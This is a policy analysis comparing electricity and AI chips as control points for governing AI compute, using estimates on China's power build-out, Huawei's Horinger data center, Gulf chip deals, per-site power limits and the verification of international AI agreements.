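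DeepSeek may now be doing without the best chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Each has about half the performance of an H100, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s. It would use about half the 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### How much electricity China has

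China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind (pv magazine, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026) and about 93 GW of coal and gas (The Star, *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows*, 2026). If CSIS's percentages for the PJM grid also applied in China, planners could rely on roughly 160 GW of the new capacity when demand peaks. That is still about ten times the dependable capacity that SemiAnalysis thinks the United States adds in a year.

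China is adding generating capacity more slowly than before, but still quickly. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports a total of 4,160 GW at the end of October, about 270 GW more than at the end of 2025. The average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Some of that drop reflects the growing share of solar and wind, which run for fewer hours than coal plants. But large producers generated only 1.8% more electricity while capacity grew by 10.9%, so China probably has more spare capacity than before.

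*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, about a third of the world's electricity, and plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030. AI chips need very little of this electricity. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million 2026 chips drew as much power as a chip in a CloudMatrix system, together they would use about 15 billion kWh a year, or 0.15% of China's output.

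But some regions of China are short of power. Most Chinese data centers are in or near big eastern cities such as Beijing and Shanghai. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that these places have trouble supplying enough electricity and have restricted new data centers. He added that provinces mostly run their own grids, which makes it hard to send power from the windy, sunny west to the east. The government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030, the first to cover AI's power demand, calls for closer coordination between electricity supply and computing capacity (Digitimes' *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026)).

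Local governments in China also use electricity prices to influence which chips companies buy. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that some of the largest data centers get up to half off their power bills if they use domestic chips. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the provinces offering the discount, and says data centers with foreign chips don't qualify.

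According to the same Financial Times report, Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market (Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the Power Efficiency*). They would therefore need 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work, and a 50% discount on electricity would offset the entire extra cost. The subsidy probably isn't the main reason companies switched to Chinese chips, though, because the central government had also banned certain Nvidia chips.

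### What the chip shortage means at Horinger

Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power from satellite images of its cooling equipment and its mix of chips from Huawei's sales. They found three AI buildings in operation and a fourth almost ready. They estimate that the three hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

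By December, Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis had risen to about 18 times Horinger's. Horinger also gets less computing from its electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts. That gives Horinger the computing capacity of about 480 H100s per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2.

Power doesn't seem to be holding the site back. The four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, but Epoch AI expects them to use only 216 when all four are open, because it assumes that about a quarter of the rack space is empty. That assumption comes from an occupancy rate for the whole Horinger area, so it is weak evidence about Huawei's buildings. National sales figures are stronger evidence of a chip shortage. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend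 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which together would have less than half the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Another building at Horinger should open in early 2028. It would raise the power of the site's computing equipment by about 63%, from 216 to 351 megawatts, but computing capacity by only about 36%, from the equivalent of 104,000 H100s to 141,000. Huawei can accept less computing per megawatt because electricity is plentiful there.

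China's share of the world's AI computing is correspondingly small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. Smuggled chips probably made up about a third of China's total through 2025. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing, at least by rated performance, partly because Nvidia's official exports paused (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

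### The United States and the Gulf states

American companies can buy the best chips but often wait years for a grid connection. In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on, except in China, perhaps within the year (Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*). That had not happened by the autumn, when Nvidia expected its supply to fall far short of demand. OpenAI warns that the United States can't keep its lead in AI while an "electron gap" with China persists. So far, the gap has delayed American companies and raised their costs, but they can bring in generators, install more efficient chips or build in another country.

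The Gulf states offer energy and money in return for chips. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts, less than 2% of the campus's planned capacity. The rest of the campus is of little use for advanced AI until the United States approves more chips.

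Such a deal also gives the host some leverage, because the Emirati government controls the power that runs American companies' chips in Abu Dhabi. War in the region is another risk. During the war in Iran in April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide construction of AI data centers, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

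### Energy exports as leverage

A government can't disconnect a data center in another country, but it might withhold the equipment or fuel that the other country's power system needs.

| Export | Main suppliers | Effect of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | Delays new gas plants; old ones eventually lack spare parts |
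| Large transformers | Manufacturers in Europe, South Korea, Japan, Mexico and China | Delays new plants and grid connections |
| Solar panels and batteries | Mostly China | Delays new solar sites; existing ones keep working |
| Natural gas | US, Qatar, Australia, Russia | Reduces power output once stored gas runs out |

The United States and its allies could restrict sales of large turbines, but this would hardly affect China. Solar and wind made up about 80% of the capacity China added in 2025, and it builds its own solar panels, wind turbines and coal plants. A turbine ban would hurt the Gulf states more, since they generate most of their electricity from gas. But the United States can already refuse them chips, which would affect their AI plans sooner without harming their other electricity users.

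Buyers can also get around restrictions on turbines. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, EU sanctions banned companies from supplying power equipment there. In 2017, four Siemens turbines that had been sold for a project in southern Russia turned up in Crimea.

The United States is the vulnerable side when it comes to electrical equipment. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Yew and Wen that the country doesn't make enough transformers and depends heavily on imports, including from China. American developers who want to use solar power instead of the grid would also need batteries, and China makes most of the world's supply. In October 2025, China announced export controls on advanced lithium batteries, then suspended them a month later during a trade truce. Because transformers and batteries last for years, a cutoff would slow the construction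 of new American data centers without shutting down existing ones.

Cutting off fuel works faster but is hard to target at AI. When Russia stopped most of its pipeline gas to the EU in 2022, prices soared, but European countries bought gas elsewhere, used less of it and avoided widespread blackouts. A government that lost some of its fuel could also ration other users to keep its AI data centers running, since they need only a small part of the supply. China is especially well protected against a gas cutoff because it gets only a few percent of its electricity from gas.

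Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and generates almost half of its electricity from imported gas. A blockade that stopped gas shipments could do far more damage to American AI than cutting off the supply of transformers or batteries, because the factories that make American AI's chips would lose power.

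## Is electricity a more durable control point than chips?

Chips are the more durable control point as long as a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Buyers have to return to those companies every few years, while a grid connection lasts for decades. A fixed limit on a site's power would also allow about 29 times as much computing after ten years, because chips become more energy-efficient. Electricity's one lasting advantage is that a government can cut power to any known site on its territory, whoever made the chips there. The two controls therefore work better together than alone.

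### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than other inputs to AI:

- detectability: an authority can find large amounts of it;
- excludability: whoever holds it can keep others from using it;
- quantifiability: an authority can measure how much someone has;
- supply chain concentration: a few suppliers dominate important stages of production.

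They rate compute high on all four, but don't rate data, algorithms or talent high on any. They don't rate electricity, so the table's ratings for electricity are inferences from the evidence on supply, detection and law.

| Property | Chips | Electricity | Reason for electricity's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | High for large sites, low for small ones | Large sites need visible power and cooling equipment |
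| Excludability | High | Medium | A utility can disconnect a customer, but the customer can generate power |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Meters are accurate, but computing per kilowatt-hour keeps changing |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Thousands of plants generate electricity, and buyers can build more |

Chips are rated highly on detectability in large part because power use and cooling equipment make large clusters easy to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the chips themselves don't look distinctive. But chip sales leave records, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. A utility knows how much electricity each customer buys, but often not what the customer uses it for.

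Electricity is harder to withhold than chips because buyers can get it from another source. A company without a grid connection can bring in generators, which would raise a one-gigawatt site's total cost by less than a fifth, while a company that loses access to the American, Taiwanese and Dutch firms in the chip supply chain has no equally good alternative.

Chips are easy to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia's H100 also contains counters that record how many operations it performs, although engineers designed them for debugging and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Electricity meters are at least as accurate, but they give only a rough measure of computing because the largest AI sites range from about 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

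Chips and electricity differ most in supply chain concentration. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors for advanced AI chips, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of their high-bandwidth memory. Power equipment has bottlenecks too, but Patel considers its supply chains "way simpler than chips". A government can also restrict sales of AI accelerators without affecting most households, which it can't do with the general power supply.

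### How often the chance to intervene comes back

Owners usually expect AI chips to last about five years, so whoever controls chip sales gets a new chance to set conditions with each purchase. Rapid growth in computing capacity makes this control take effect much faster than the five-year life suggests. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held and nobody retired old chips, about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity would be less than a year old. A country that had 10% of the total and lost access to new chips would see its share fall to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. If growth stopped, the effect would be far slower, because owners would replace only about a fifth of their chips each year.

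People disagree about how long chips stay useful. According to Patel, the investor Michael Burry says they last three years or less, because each new generation makes older chips less competitive. Patel calculates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. But new chips are scarce, so the rent depends on what an H100 can earn with the latest models. Patel concluded in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. By making chips scarce, chip controls could give owners a reason to keep old chips running, which would slightly weaken the controls.

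A power plant or grid connection lasts for decades. Once a site is connected, the owner can install better chips without asking for more power. A developer that wants a larger site has to apply again, which gives regulators another chance to set conditions, but only as long as more computing requires more power.

Authorities keep their influence after a data center connects to the grid if they can curtail its supply, as Texas and Québec can for some users. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes how the data center company Verrus and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory used a 70-megawatt testbed to show that a data center can cut its demand quickly. They also showed that a site can disconnect from the grid and keep running on its own power, which is called "seamless islanding". The same equipment can therefore make a data center both easier to curtail and less dependent on the grid.

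### What a 100-megawatt limit allows

Suppose a government limits the computing equipment at any site to 100 megawatts. At the ratio Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, such a site could hold the equivalent of 118,000 H100s. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year and the owner keeps buying new chips, the capacity after n years is:

118,000 × 1.4ⁿ

The table compares this with the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates it took to train Grok 4. The last column shows how far the government would have to lower the limit to keep the permitted amount of computing constant.

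| Years from now | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Limit that keeps computing constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 118,000 | 87 days | 100 MW |
| 5 | 635,000 | 16 days | 19 MW |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 3 days | 3.5 MW |
| 15 | 18 million | 13 hours | 0.6 MW |

After ten years, a site within the limit could have more than twice the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has now. This result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 60% a year. At that rate, the same limit would allow 110 times as much computing after ten years as at the start, compared with 14 times as much at 30% a year.

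A government could lower the limit by 29% a year to offset a 40% annual improvement in efficiency. After about seven years the limit would reach 10 megawatts, and satellites may not reliably find data centers that use less power than that. Each reduction would also force existing sites to use less power or apply for an exemption.

More efficient chips don't weaken a limit set in operations per second, but better algorithms weaken both that kind of limit and a limit on electricity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this effect, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three to four each year.

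If the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by 90% in about 25 months. The power needed would fall by 90% in about 19 months, because chips would also be getting more efficient. A limit on computing would therefore last only about six months longer than a limit on power. Anyone who wanted to hold AI below a fixed capability would have to keep tightening whichever limit they used.

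Progress may be much faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. The estimate rests partly on weights that the author chose by judgment, and it describes the models that match a capability with the least training compute, when other models may already have that capability. If it is right, either limit would have to be cut tenfold in less than seven months.

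### When less hardware is enough

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* distinguishes two effects of cheaper computing. More people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and everyone gets more capability for the same money (the performance effect).

Which effect matters more depends on what a government fears. A government worried mainly about the most capable models can concentrate on the largest data centers, where power use is a good guide to AI computing. One worried about a fixed capability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, will have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Controlling only large sites would give others some time to prepare, but wouldn't stop smaller developers from reaching that capability later.

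Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that as the necessary hardware shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impractical. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary outdoor cooling units and draw about 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide use at least that much.

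They may be too pessimistic about countries whose utilities cooperate, since Parshall's calculations suggest that a utility could often pick out as few as 16 chips on a separate meter.

Tracking new chips depends much less on the size of a site, because inspectors can register each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data center. But if a small number of chips were enough for dangerous work, thieves could more easily divert that many in transit. Less advanced chips might also eventually become good enough for such work, and a country could then make them in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

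*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* shows how a government could keep its power use from revealing a large training run. The government could split a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if this raised the cost of training by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Some governments also have unusual sources of power. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more.

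But the government in this example needs 100,000 chips that nobody is tracking. Sales controls could prevent it from getting them, while regulators using power controls would have to find all the sites afterward. Chip tracking works best if it starts early. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips may have no traceable owner, and if sales keep growing at the present rate, a one-year delay would make the untracked stock much larger.

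### Two years or fifteen

The next table compares how well five controls could work if AI able to do most human work is about two years away and if it is about fifteen. The ratings are inferences from the evidence on delivery times, efficiency and law.

| Control | Within two years | After fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping sales of new chips | Strong, while production is concentrated | Weak if many countries make advanced chips |
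| Meters and limits built into chips | Not widely available | Potentially strong if every major manufacturer uses them |
| Refusing new grid connections | Weak, since many sites due to open already have power | Useful for the largest sites |
| Cutting power to known sites | Strong, with legal authority and control of backup generators | Strong at those sites, but more computing may be elsewhere |
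| A fixed limit of 100 MW per site | Useful | Nearly useless |

A government with only two years could act fastest by stopping chip shipments and preparing to disconnect the largest sites. If AI computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about 84% of the capacity in use two years from now will come from chips not yet sold, so stopping sales would prevent most of that growth. New rules for grid connections would come too late for many data centers already under construction.

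*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or about five and a half to eight years in total. The paper rates coarse monitoring of power use as ready now, along with the billing records that cloud companies already keep.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that more countries could build their own chip industries within fifteen years. Several companies are trying to use particle accelerators as light sources for chipmaking, although Patel thinks a simple, easily expanded replacement for today's lithography machines is very unlikely by 2030. Highly capable AI might also invent other ways to make chips.

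Long timelines don't clearly favor electricity, though. Over the same fifteen years, the computing possible within 100 megawatts would grow about 156-fold, and developers would have time to build private power supplies. Electricity would become the more durable control if chip production spread widely while dangerous AI still required very large data centers. Better algorithms make that combination less likely for any fixed capability, but it is still plausible for the most advanced models, because their developers may keep using all the computing they can get.

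### The case for electricity

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* calls electricity a "key lever", and CSIS says data center developers prioritize getting power quickly over access to advanced chips. But neither argues that control over electricity will outlast control over chips.

The best argument that electricity is the more durable control point is an inference from how the two controls fail. Export controls don't stop a company from using chips it has smuggled, stockpiled or made domestically, but all of those chips need power. Almost every government can also regulate electricity on its own territory, while only a few, such as the American, Dutch and Taiwanese ones, have much influence over the chip supply chain. Electricity would keep these advantages even if a dozen countries learned to make advanced chips.

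Power controls also require less access to what customers are doing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a mechanism for inspecting computations inside chips would be a government-mandated security vulnerability. At worst, the mechanism would let officials monitor all AI computing on those chips, and it could push AI use into an underground market. The paper accepts that rules for data centers can achieve some domestic aims. An ordinary electricity meter can't read a customer's data or model, although detailed readings may reveal when the customer is training a model.

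The case for electricity is strongest for a government that wants to regulate large sites in its own country. Controlling electricity gives that government little influence over a rival with plentiful power, and it doesn't work if the authorities themselves want to evade an agreement.

### The case for chips

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that compute is an especially important focus for regulation because it is feasible to govern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of data centers, because small data centers are hard to find and chips are closer to the activity that regulators want to control.

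A rule based on power would cover many sites that have nothing to do with advanced AI. If operators had to declare every data center above 5 megawatts to foreign inspectors, the list would include hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks. The inspectors would then have to check whether each site had AI chips, so they might as well have tracked the chips from the start.

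This objection is weaker than it used to be. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so AI's share is probably much higher now. A power threshold of several hundred megawatts would now catch mostly AI sites, but it would miss the small ones that make hidden training possible.

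Chip controls also have a problem with definitions. The US government has already had to revise the performance criteria that determine which chips its export controls cover. If developers learned to train advanced models on large numbers of gaming chips, regulators would have to monitor consumer hardware or accept a gap in the controls. But chip controls can limit what a rival country acquires, which control over domestic electricity can't do.

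### Using each to check the other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors chip tracking but also recommends monitoring data center construction. The draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines the two as well. Authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors could check samples of those records, compare them with data center inventories, and use satellite images and power data to look for undeclared sites.

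Suppose a company registers 10,000 H100s at one site. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the figure implied by the 5,000-chip example, they should need about 12 megawatts at most. If the meter shows 18 megawatts, the extra 6 could be powering 5,000 unregistered chips, but they could also be powering ordinary servers or an inefficient cooling system, so inspectors would have to visit.

The register can expose gaps in the power data too. If the company bought 10,000 chips but its declared sites together never draw more than 6 megawatts, some of the chips may be running elsewhere, sitting in storage, or waiting for a data center to open.

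Epoch AI already makes a similar comparison for OpenAI, which has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year. It then converts megawatts into chips using the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and other equipment. The resulting estimate is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

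The comparison is much less precise at very large sites. A 10% difference at a one-gigawatt data center is 100 megawatts, enough to power 118,000 H100-equivalents at the Colossus 2 ratio, and normal changes in use can be at least that large. So inspectors would need cameras or regular counts to detect extra chips inside an approved site.

Some data centers may appear in neither the chip register nor the utility's data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that records from suppliers of the many other specialized components in data centers could reveal a hidden one. An unexplained order for large chillers or transformers, for example, would give inspectors a lead. Even with inspections, though, authorities would probably struggle to find a data center that has strong security and is underwater or otherwise well hidden, according to the paper.
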